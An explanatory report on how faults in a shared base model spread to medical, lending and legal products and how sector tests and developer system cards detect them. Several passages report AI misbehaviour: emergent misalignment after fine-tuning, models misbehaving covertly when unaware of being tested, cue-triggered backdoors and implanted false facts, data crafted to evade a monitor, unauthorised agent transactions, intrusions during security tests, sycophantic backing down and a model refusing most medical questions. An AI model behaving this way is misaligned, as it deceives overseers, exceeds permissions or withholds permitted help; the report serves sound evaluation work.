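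*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different ways of indicating the same group change a model's answers differently. Research reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that models can also make racist decisions based on dialect alone. A triage product that gives the same advice regardless of a patient's name might still give different advice to patients who write in dialect.

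### A common origin or similar symptoms?

The 2025 medical study, the mortgage experiment and the study of everyday advice tested models directly, not through a hospital's or bank's product. The bias they found must therefore come from the models as their developers supplied them or from the researchers' prompts. Any product built on those models could show the same bias.

The bias in medicine and the bias in lending may not have the same cause. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the medical study, reported results for individual models, and their biases differed. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for homeless patients than for patients with no label. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, recommended these assessments less often for Arab and Asian patients.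 Only two of the nine models showed significant differences in triage urgency, and those two differed in which patients they treated as more urgent. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* also found that three Chinese models had different biases on the same medical tasks.

Some biases look similar across developers. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* tested whether models judge people's competence from their faces, as humans tend to. In 88% of trials, GPT-4o made the choice this bias predicts, compared with 94% for GPT-5 and 96% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Different companies trained these models, so the most likely common source is human writing and images. If so, a hospital that replaced M with a rival model would still have the problem.

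A better way to check whether failures in different sectors share an origin is to test the same models in several sectors with the same signal, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. They found no clear bias in any sector, so they had none to trace to a shared origin. An even better test would alter a single association inside the base model and see whether the gaps in triage and lending shrank together, but none of these studies did this.

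Models from several developers have changed their answers because of irrelevant details about a person, in more than one sector. But which details change the answer, and in which direction, depends on the model and the task. If a bank finds that a model treats two groups differently, a hospital that uses the same model has good reason to check its triage product, but it may not find the same gap.

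### When several firms make the same mistake

The similar credit decisions that Mills warned about could leave some people unable to borrow from anyone. Suppose that three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three rely on one model and repeat its mistakes exactly, the chance is 10%. For 10,000 creditworthy people who apply to all three lenders, the difference looks like this:

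| Outcome | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| People refused by at least one lender | 2,710 | 1,000 |
| People refused by all three | 10 | 1,000 |

Each lender has the same error rate in both columns, so its own tests would not reveal the difference. Real lenders would fall between the two, because they have different policies and their staff sometimes overrule the software. Even if only half of each lender's mistakes came from the shared model and the rest were independent, all three would refuse the same 5% or so of creditworthy applicants, about 50 times the figure if all their mistakes were independent.

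In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) developed a theory of algorithms that screen job or loan applicants. They call a market in which everyone relies on the same algorithm a "monoculture". They proved that monoculture can do harm even without the shock people usually worry about, in which conditions change suddenly and the algorithm fails everywhere at once. An algorithm may be more accurate than each firm's own judgement and still make the firms' decisions worse overall, because a second firm that uses it adds no independent opinion.

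Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. Systems that shared training data reliably did so more often. For foundation models, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how each system had adapted the model. So adapting M into a memo assistant could spread its mistakes among different borrowers or concentrate them on the same ones.

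*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that monoculture makes a person more likely to be shut out everywhere. In the table, fewer people are wrongly refused when the lenders make identical mistakes, which is one reason to hesitate before condemning monoculture. But all three lenders refuse those people, who then get no loan, whereas someone refused by only one lender can try another. For credit, concentrated mistakes are therefore worse, even though the total number of mistakes is the same.

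Using different models may reduce shared failures less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

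*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Some of the agreement on wrong answers may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead every model and a mistake in the answer key can mark them all wrong. Even so, shared errors weaken the common safeguard of comparing several models' answers, because a law firm whose models agreed would have less independent confirmation than it seemed.

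Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of this gap would be expected even with competent employers, who should agree that some applicants are unsuitable. Even so, employers using different models can all reject many of the same people.

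### When fine-tuning damages the model

A product builder can also introduce faults that spread beyond its own subject. For example, a builder that fine-tunes M on bad medical advice may get a model that gives bad medical advice and also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. Researchers have seen this kind of spread in several experiments and call it emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested how fine-tuning on wrong answers affects GPT-4o. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these fields made the model misbehave in general. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because a builder is less likely to spot them in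 its data. The researchers connected the effect to features inside the model that resemble a character, so training on bad advice seems to teach the model to act like a bad adviser on any subject.

In 2025, Turner and colleagues created three widely used training datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how models trained on them may recommend self-harm or express a wish to take over the world when asked about unrelated topics.

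Later experiments have repeated the result. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers asked three fine-tuned models 168 questions from unrelated subjects, eight times each. The model trained on medical data gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a widely used open-weight model, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The researchers reduced the rate to between 21% and 24% by adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty as it ran. A builder that reaches M only through an API could not make that adjustment itself.

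These experiments used large amounts of deliberately bad advice, which no sensible builder would choose. They do not show that a few errors in a hospital's records would have the same effect. Ordinary data also seems to protect the model. *Activation Oracles* used ordinary conversation for half of the training data, and the misbehaviour almost disappeared in five of its six models. The sixth, trained on risky financial advice, still gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

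Damage from fine-tuning stays in the builder's own copy of the model. If the maker of the memo assistant fine-tuned M on bad financial advice, the hospital's triage product would not change, because it uses a different copy. But the assistant might start giving bank staff dangerous health advice, and the bank, which checks its memos for sound lending, would have no particular reason to test for that.

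## Can a sector's own tests find a failure that began in the base model?

A hospital, bank or law firm that tests its own product can often detect a fault that began in the base model, because the fault changes the answers people get. It can seldom tell from those tests where the fault began. If it finds nothing wrong, it can conclude only that any fault is probably uncommon.

Suppose a hospital tries the triage product built on M on 1,000 cases. If the product tells a patient with chest pain to book an appointment and a nurse marks the advice as dangerous, the hospital has seen a failure. To know that M caused it, somebody has to rule out the product builder's instructions, the guidelines the software retrieved, and the way the patient described the pain. If all 1,000 answers are good, the hospital would like to conclude that M has no such fault, but this is much harder to establish than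 the existence of a failure or its cause.

### The chance of seeing a rare flaw

Suppose that M has a flaw that spoils one answer in 2,000, and that the hospital, the bank and the law firm each test their own product with 1,000 questions. The chance that the hospital gets 1,000 good answers is (1,999/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%, so it has a 39% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. The bank and the law firm have the same chance, which gives these odds for the three together:

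| Who sees the flaw | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 22% |
| One sector only | 43% |
| At least two sectors | 34% |

Finding the flaw in two sectors would hint at a common origin, but this happens only about a third of the time, and the two testers would still have to compare results. The most likely result is that testers in only one sector find it, usually as a single bad answer, and treat it as a problem with their own product.

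If the three pooled their 3,000 results, the hospital's chance of finding out about the flaw would rise from 39% to 78%. Pooling adds no evidence, since the chance that at least one of the three sees the flaw is 78% either way.

A flaw this rare still matters, because a triage product that gives one piece of advice in each of 20,000 monthly conversations would give bad advice about ten times a month.

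Passing every test puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate but can't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.3%, a tester would have only a 5% chance of running 1,000 tests without a failure. So 1,000 good answers rule out rates above about 0.3%, or one in 333, with 95% confidence. M's flaw is six times rarer, at about one in 2,000. Pooling 3,000 clean results would lower the limit to about 0.1%, and lowering it to the rate of M's flaw would take about 6,000.

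These figures assume that the tests are independent and representative of real use, that the graders recognise every bad answer, and that the flaw is equally common in all three sectors. Real tests usually don't fully meet these conditions, mostly in ways that make the chance of finding the flaw lower than these figures.

Test questions are not independent when testers make many of them from a few cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests medical advice using 100 consultations and ten altered versions of each, for a total of 1,100 questions. A model's scores on versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85, so 1,100 scores estimate its average about as precisely as 116 to 183 independent ones would. The loss can be greater for a rare flaw. If the flaw affects either every version of a case or none, the 1,100 questions are no more likely to reveal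 it than the original 100. The chance is about 5%, compared with 42% for 1,100 independent questions.

Unrepresentative questions can weaken a test more than dependent ones. Suppose M's flaw is that it tends to back down when users object. If users object in one conversation in 100, and M wrongly backs down in one in 20 of those, the flaw again appears in one conversation in 2,000. A tester who copies real use has a 39% chance of seeing it in 1,000 conversations. A tester who asks 1,000 exam questions and never objects has no chance of seeing it. A tester who suspects the flaw and objects every time has a 99.4% chance of seeing it in 100 conversations.

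Knowing what to look for helps a great deal, so a warning from another sector could be more useful to the hospital than several thousand extra test cases. Flaws tied to rare inputs are hard to find because an unusual combination of drugs, a dialect or a particular turn of phrase may never appear in the test set. When such an input is missing, the calculation for 1,000 representative questions does not cover the flaws it triggers.

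Testers can also search for such inputs automatically. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and kept the ones that each model answered correctly. A second AI system then altered those questions over up to five rounds, choosing each new change based on the model's reply. Changes included adding distracting stories, extra wrong options or physiologically impossible values. The models ended up giving wrong answers to 94% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

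The 94% error rate overstates what patients should expect, because the attacking system kept going until it succeeded or ran out of rounds. A search like this shows that a failure exists and what triggers it, but a hospital would need a representative sample to estimate how often it will happen in a clinic. The two methods work best together.

### What sector experts find

General tests miss errors a specialist would notice, and NOHARM is the best evidence of this in medicine. Its cases came from questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect the patients. Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Twenty-nine physicians, most of them specialists, rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm could result from taking or omitting it.

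In the first version of the study, published in December 2025, Wu and colleagues tested 31 models. The worst gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases and the best in roughly 9%. About 77% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. An omission is easy to overlook when everything the model wrote is correct. Reviewers have to know what the advice should have included, which is why the study needed so many hours of specialists' time.

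Scores on general benchmarks predicted these results only moderately. Safety had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. These correlations account for about 37% to 41% of the variation in safety between models. MedQA scores had no statistically significant correlation with safety. A hospital would do better choosing a model by its general scores than by choosing at random, but it could still pick one with a poor record on omissions.

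The harm rates don't measure how often patients are harmed in practice. Many of the models are now old, and the grading often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. The study also treated each answer as a complete consultation, which a careful doctor wouldn't do. Advising no action would have risked severe harm in about 29% of cases, more than any model did.

Smaller studies also show sector tests catching failures that general tests miss. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that Gemini 2.5, then fourth on a general leaderboard, came 11th on questions about Swedish medicine. A small Llama model scored badly on the same test because it declined to answer 74% of the questions and told the user to see a professional. A hospital that saw only the score might have concluded that the model knew little medicine. It would have had to read the answers to discover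 the refusals, which further medical training data might not fix.

The tendency to agree with users, the clearest shared failure described so far, has also appeared in a medical test. *When helpfulness backfires* tested models with illogical requests about common drugs, and the models often complied even when they had the knowledge to recognize the flaw. Those models would have scored well on a test of knowledge alone. A sector's own test can therefore expose a fault that probably has nothing to do with medicine, if the test is designed to put the model under pressure.

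Some failures appear only when ordinary people use the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Participants imagined they were the patient, decided what to do and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups could each consult a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

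| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a chatbot chose the right response about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find out why. In 16 of the 30 they examined closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models' responses still included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but they also included wrong ones, and users were poor at telling them apart. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency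 care.

The usual substitutes for human testers did not predict these problems. Models sometimes scored above 80% on MedQA questions about conditions on which their users scored below 20%. The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they struggled with different scenarios.

The trial took place in 2024, and today's models are much stronger and may ask better questions. The trial also does not show that AI advice is useless to everyone. In the 2026 version of NOHARM, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, and access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, although many barely used it. Doctors know which details to pass on and can recognise a good suggestion. A triage product for nurses and one for patients therefore need separate tests, even if both run on M.

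The trial is less helpful for finding where a failure began. The contradictory advice about the headache may have come from the model, while the missing symptoms came from the users. A hospital that ran a similar trial would see both as wrong decisions by patients. It would have good reason not to launch the product, but it wouldn't yet know whether to ask for a better model, better questions for patients, or both.

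### Leaked questions and models that recognise tests

A test also loses value if the model saw the questions in training, a risk the FDA has raised about public benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) puts the share of leaked test examples at 96% for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. After answering one question, some publicly available pre-trained models went on to reproduce other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt, which indicates that they had seen this material in training.

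Those benchmarks are general, but professional subjects show signs of the same problem. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), accuracy on law questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, fell by 19.8 percentage points when the researchers replaced the familiar wording with indirect references. They conclude that the original scores largely reflected familiarity with particular phrasings. Indirect wording can also make a question harder for someone who has never seen it, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. Either way, a law firm whose clients describe their problems indirectly should expect lower accuracy than the published score.

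The obvious remedy is to keep the questions private. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested 20 models on Financial Touchstone, a set of questions about companies' annual reports. The set's creator kept the questions off the web until publication. The study also compared models whose training data ended at different dates, because a leak should raise the scores of the later ones.

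Wu and colleagues also tested how a system's scores would look if it had already seen the answers. They published 30% of their cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private. They then built two contaminated systems, one with the public answers added to its prompt and one fine-tuned on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the study showed that pattern.

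Hospitals, banks and law firms have an advantage in testing because their files contain many cases that have never been on the web. They can lose it by sending those cases to a company that keeps them for training. Wu and colleagues asked the suppliers of clinical search products to retain no data, and a hospital could require the same in its contract.

A model can notice that it is being tested even when the questions are private. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that the most capable models can often do this, and offers a way to measure how recognisable a given benchmark is. The ability isn't limited to the leading companies' systems. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied it in 37 open models from seven families, and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was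 measured.

Recognising a test matters if it changes a model's answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested can make a model look safer than it is.

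It is less clear how much a model's ability to detect tests matters for a triage product or a credit memo. The experiments concerned covert misbehaviour, and detecting a test won't help a model that can't recognise the signs of a stroke. It could more plausibly hide a tendency to agree, since a model might hold its position more firmly when the input looks like a test. Neat written cases with every relevant detail are probably the easiest to recognise as tests. Shadow deployment, one of the methods in the FDA's discussion paper, avoids most of the problem because the inputs come from real patients.

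### Flaws that ordinary scores do not reveal

Researchers have also built models with faults that normal tests would likely miss. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how changing 1.1% of a model's weights implanted false biomedical facts, a method checked on 1,025 such facts. The altered model repeated the false facts but did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. An attacker would need access to the weights, so the danger is greatest when a product builder downloads an open-weight model from a source it hasn't checked.

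The hospital would see the error at once if it asked about the right drug, but it would have no reason to pick that drug out of thousands, and the model's exam score would look normal. A better defence is to check the answers as the product gives them. Software could compare every drug and dose with a medicines reference, much as a law firm can compare quotations with the cited decision. Nobody would have to guess beforehand where the error was, although the check would miss an error that led the model to leave something out.

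Training data can also carry faults that are hard to see in advance. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned small models on problematic data that had little effect by itself. Once they mixed in clean data, the models acquired a hidden behaviour that appeared mainly when a prompt contained a particular cue. In a harmless demonstration, one model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained a particular user's name, and never when it didn't. The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 7% to 16% with the cue and stayed about the same without it.

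The calculation for representative tests doesn't work for hidden behaviour of this kind. If none of the bank's test files contain the cue, the memo assistant will pass every time, whether there are 1,000 files or 100,000. The experiment also reveals a problem with screening data by training a model on it and looking for bad effects. Clarke and colleagues point out that the same examples can be nearly harmless in one training set and create a hidden flaw in another.

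Screening the content of training data has limits too. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude produce training data intended to misalign a small experimental model without alerting a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. The exercise favoured the attacker, because Claude could practise against the monitor. Anthropic also has other defences and never deployed the resulting models. The exercise therefore revealed a possible gap in one safeguard, not a fault in any product that a hospital can buy.

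In all three studies, people created the fault on purpose, and none of them shows how often such faults arise by accident. They do show that a model can have a serious fault and still get a normal score.

Developers face the same difficulty, even though they have far more data than any sector. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts. A fourth incident came to light in August, when staff were gathering records for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The second result deserves much more confidence than the first because the company looked in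 many more places. A hospital with 1,000 clean tests should likewise check which situations those tests didn't cover.

### Tracing a fault to its origin

Once someone has seen a failure, they can find out more by changing one part of the product at a time and running the same cases again. Four comparisons are useful:

| Comparison | What it can show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the cases on M without the rest of the product | Whether the fault remains without the builder's instructions, retrieval and fine-tuning | M's name and exact version, a way to use it directly, and the full text that the product sent to it |
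| Run the product on another model | Whether the fault depends on M | Control of the product's software |
| Run the cases on an earlier version of M | Whether an update introduced the fault | The earlier version, which the developer has to keep available |
| Compare incident reports across sectors | Whether unrelated products on M fail in the same way | Reports that name the model and version, and someone who can read them all |

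The product builder is best placed to make the first three comparisons. The hospital usually can't, because it sees only the finished product. It can help by keeping the failed conversation, with the date and time, and passing it on. Confidentiality may prevent the hospital from sending a real patient's words to another company. In that case, it can rewrite the case with different personal details, as Wu and colleagues did with their cases, and check that the product still fails.

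If M goes wrong only once in 2,000 answers, running another 1,000 random cases on each version would probably produce too few failures to compare. Testers can compare the versions more efficiently by taking the one conversation that failed and running it 50 times on each, along with some rewordings. If the full product fails in 20 of the 50 runs and M alone fails in 19, the builder's additions probably aren't the cause. If M alone never fails, they probably play some part.

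Changing one part at a time can still give a misleading answer when the fault comes from a combination. Take the earlier example in which M gives way a little too easily and the product builder adds an instruction to reassure anxious patients. A tester might run 200 conversations in which a patient with chest pain insists that it is indigestion, and count how often the product backs down (the numbers are invented):

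| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| M | 8 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Another model | 6 of 200 | 9 of 200 |

M's developer could blame the builder, because removing the instruction cuts the failures from 30 to 8 (top row), and the builder could blame the developer, because replacing M cuts them to 9 (right-hand column). Both comparisons are accurate, but all four results are needed to show that most of the failures come from the combination of M and the instruction. The hospital can fix the product by changing either one, but another builder that writes a similar instruction for M would have the same problem.

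Another weakness of trying a second model is that different models can make the same mistake. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Shared learned associations or overlapping training data could explain this, but the study could not identify the cause. If the triage product makes the same error on M and on its rival, the fault may lie in the retrieved guideline, in the case, or in something both models learned. Running the case on both models without the guideline would narrow this down, but it couldn't distinguish a fault in the case from one that both models learned.

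Comparing a model with an earlier version works well for faults that arrive with an update, such as the excessive agreement that OpenAI introduced into ChatGPT in April 2025. It doesn't help with an error that M has had since its first release. An intermittent server fault may not reappear in any kind of rerun, so the builder needs a dated record of the original answers and the developer needs to check what its servers were doing at the time.

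Even a clear result shows only that the fault is somewhere in M, not whether it came from the text M was first trained on, the ratings that people gave to its answers, or the safety training. Tracing the fault to a stage of training requires the training data or saved copies of the model from before and after that stage, and normally only the developer has them. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), for example, analysed 705 failures that users had reported with three families of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. It covered fine-tuning and everyday use but left out pre-training, which it describes as opaque and managed by the provider.

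A hospital doesn't always need to know where a fault began. If the builder can show that a different instruction removes the fault, the hospital can use the repaired product. The origin matters more to everyone else who uses M, because their products may have the same fault and they may have no test for it.

Comparing incident reports could reach those other users, but today's reports make this difficult. Courts seldom record which AI tool a lawyer used, let alone its base model. The FCA's proposal to include AI failures in major incident reports would help within British finance if the reports named the model. Different sectors would also describe the same fault differently. A hospital might report that a patient was assigned the wrong level of urgency, a bank might report that an analyst revised a memo without evidence, and a law firm might report that a research note was wrong. Nobody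 would connect the three reports unless each also recorded that the model had changed its answer after the user objected.

Anyone comparing the failure reports also needs to know how widely each base model is used. If model M appears in 60% of the reports and is used in 60% of the products, this is no evidence that it is worse than its rivals. If it is used in only 20% of the products, there is reason to run the same cases on M alone.

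## What do developers test, and what do they tell the firms that build on their models?

The leading developers publish long reports on whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether the models could escape human control. They publish much less on how well the models advise patients, banks or lawyers, although OpenAI regularly reports scores on health tests. Firms that build products on a model receive instructions for using it and can usually stay on a fixed version for a time, but they rarely receive information on how often it will fail in their own products.

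### What the system cards cover

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. The page numbers in OpenAI's contents list give a rough idea of its priorities:

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Responses to harmful requests | 7–12 |
| Resistance to attackers who try to manipulate the model | 13–16 |
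| Health | 17–19 |
| Factual errors | 19 |
| Alignment, such as respecting restrictions and not deceiving users | 20–43 |
| Monitorability, or whether people can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning | 43–70 |
| Preparedness, which covers dangerous capabilities such as hacking | From 71 |

The document spends about two pages on health and about 50 on alignment and monitorability. Its first 70 pages have no chapter on finance or law. None of the seven points in its opening safety summary concerns the quality of medical, financial or legal advice. Page counts are a crude measure, since a table of health scores needs less explanation than a new test for deception.

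Some of the general tests still matter to a bank. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and recorded unintended results. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 38.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI added its standard instructions on when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol. OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. But a bank that built an agent on the older model without those instructions would lack most of the protection against unauthorised transactions.

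Health also appears in OpenAI's updates of 7 and 26 October, which list a separate mental health benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses biological, hacking and self-improvement risks near the front, straight after the sections on training and internal use.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a narrower purpose. Its first 92 pages cover weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, with no chapter on medicine, finance or law. The lack of such a chapter does not mean that Google never tests medical advice.

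Anthropic's cards have a similar emphasis. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the next card, concentrating on what is new and working through chapters on dangerous capabilities, hacking, safeguards, agents and alignment. Anthropic mentions finance in its marketing, where *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) promotes Fable 5.2 as setting "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences".

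Anthropic's biology tests show how much effort a developer can put into one subject. Specialists worked with Mythos 5.2 on demanding research tasks, and graders scored their reports. In a task on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds still rest on loose judgement, though he thinks most of those decisions are good.

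There is a sound reason for these priorities: a hospital can test a triage product before using it, but no hospital will find out whether M helps people make weapons. If the developer doesn't check for that, perhaps nobody will. The same reasoning applies to some ordinary faults. Only the developer can retrain M to stop giving way when a patient objects. The contents list for GPT-6 Astra has no heading for that fault before page 71, though a broader heading could cover a test of it.

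### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench, its public test of health advice, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. Physicians wrote criteria for judging each reply and gave each criterion a value between −10 and +10 points. Another language model decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned minus any deductions, divided by the maximum possible.

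A conversation about chest pain might have these criteria (the example is invented):

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Explains which symptoms make this urgent | +6 |
| Uses plain language | +4 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −9 |

The maximum is 20 points. A reply that tells the patient in plain language to call an ambulance, without explaining why, earns 14 points, or 70%. One that explains the danger clearly but never mentions an ambulance earns 10, or 50%. The second reply could lead to the patient's death, yet it scores only 20 percentage points less. An average over thousands of conversations therefore can't show how many replies contained a dangerous omission.

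HealthBench Hard is a more difficult selection of the conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that several physicians agreed on. A newer test, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians. OpenAI reported these scores out of 100 in September 2026, with the scores before an adjustment for length in brackets:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
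| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |

OpenAI adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for length because a longer reply has more chances to meet the grading criteria, even if it is longer than readers want. A reply loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a reply under 2,000 gains points at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points.

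The adjustment changes which model comes first. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.5 points before the adjustment and trails it by 1.8 points afterwards. Penalising padding is reasonable, and OpenAI published both sets of figures. But if a hospital saw only one set, its conclusion about whether the newer model was better could depend on which set it saw.

OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, so small differences in score no longer reveal much about ability. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on that test better predicted gains on other tests it runs internally. Outsiders can't check that claim without the internal results.

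### A developer that grades its own model

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, chose how to run it and reported the results. It also uses its health tests to support claims about its products. In June 2026 it said that GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's free default model, performed about as well as its frontier models on OpenAI's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

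Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that a network of physicians reviews the models' answers, identifies failures and helps develop the criteria for judging them. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but if those physicians overlook something, such as how a patient with little English reads an answer, the model and its test may share that gap, and the company could overrate the model without intending to.

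On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had set up the test wrongly. A firm building on the model that had copied the original scores into its records would have had to replace them.

In OpenAI's favour, HealthBench is public, so a university or a rival can rerun it. OpenAI also put the correction at the top of the card, while many companies would not tell customers that their own benchmark is becoming less useful. The scores are more useful for comparing OpenAI's models with one another than with a competitor's, and they provide little evidence about M's triage product, which has its own instructions and guidelines.

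HealthBench also grades only a single reply, so it doesn't test how the model responds when a patient objects. OpenAI's mental health tests come closer to this, because a simulated user responds to the model and makes the conversation difficult, and graders check every reply instead of only the last. A similar test with a patient who insists that chest pain is indigestion would be very useful to the triage product's builder.

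### What a product builder receives

A firm that builds on M through an API typically gets the following, though terms differ between developers:

| What the builder receives | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Explains settings, known limits and differences from earlier models | How often M fails at the builder's own task |
| A fixed version of the model | Keeps the trained model the same until the builder switches | Changes to the developer's servers and safety filters |
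| Retirement dates | Give the builder time to test a replacement | Whether the replacement has the same faults |
| Notice of changes | Warns of new versions and features | Accidental changes, which the developer may not have noticed |
| Records of inputs and outputs | Let the builder rerun a failed case | The developer's server records and usually the model's full reasoning |

Developers' documentation can include practical advice. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes a few ways the model behaves differently from earlier ones. It also covers tasks that end too early, excessive caution that builds up, and instructions written for older models. The builder of M's triage product would want to read a guide like this closely, because an instruction to reassure anxious patients might work differently on a new version.

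A model's name doesn't always identify the exact version. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores at launch. A hospital that asks which model a product uses should therefore also ask for the exact version and the date of the tests.

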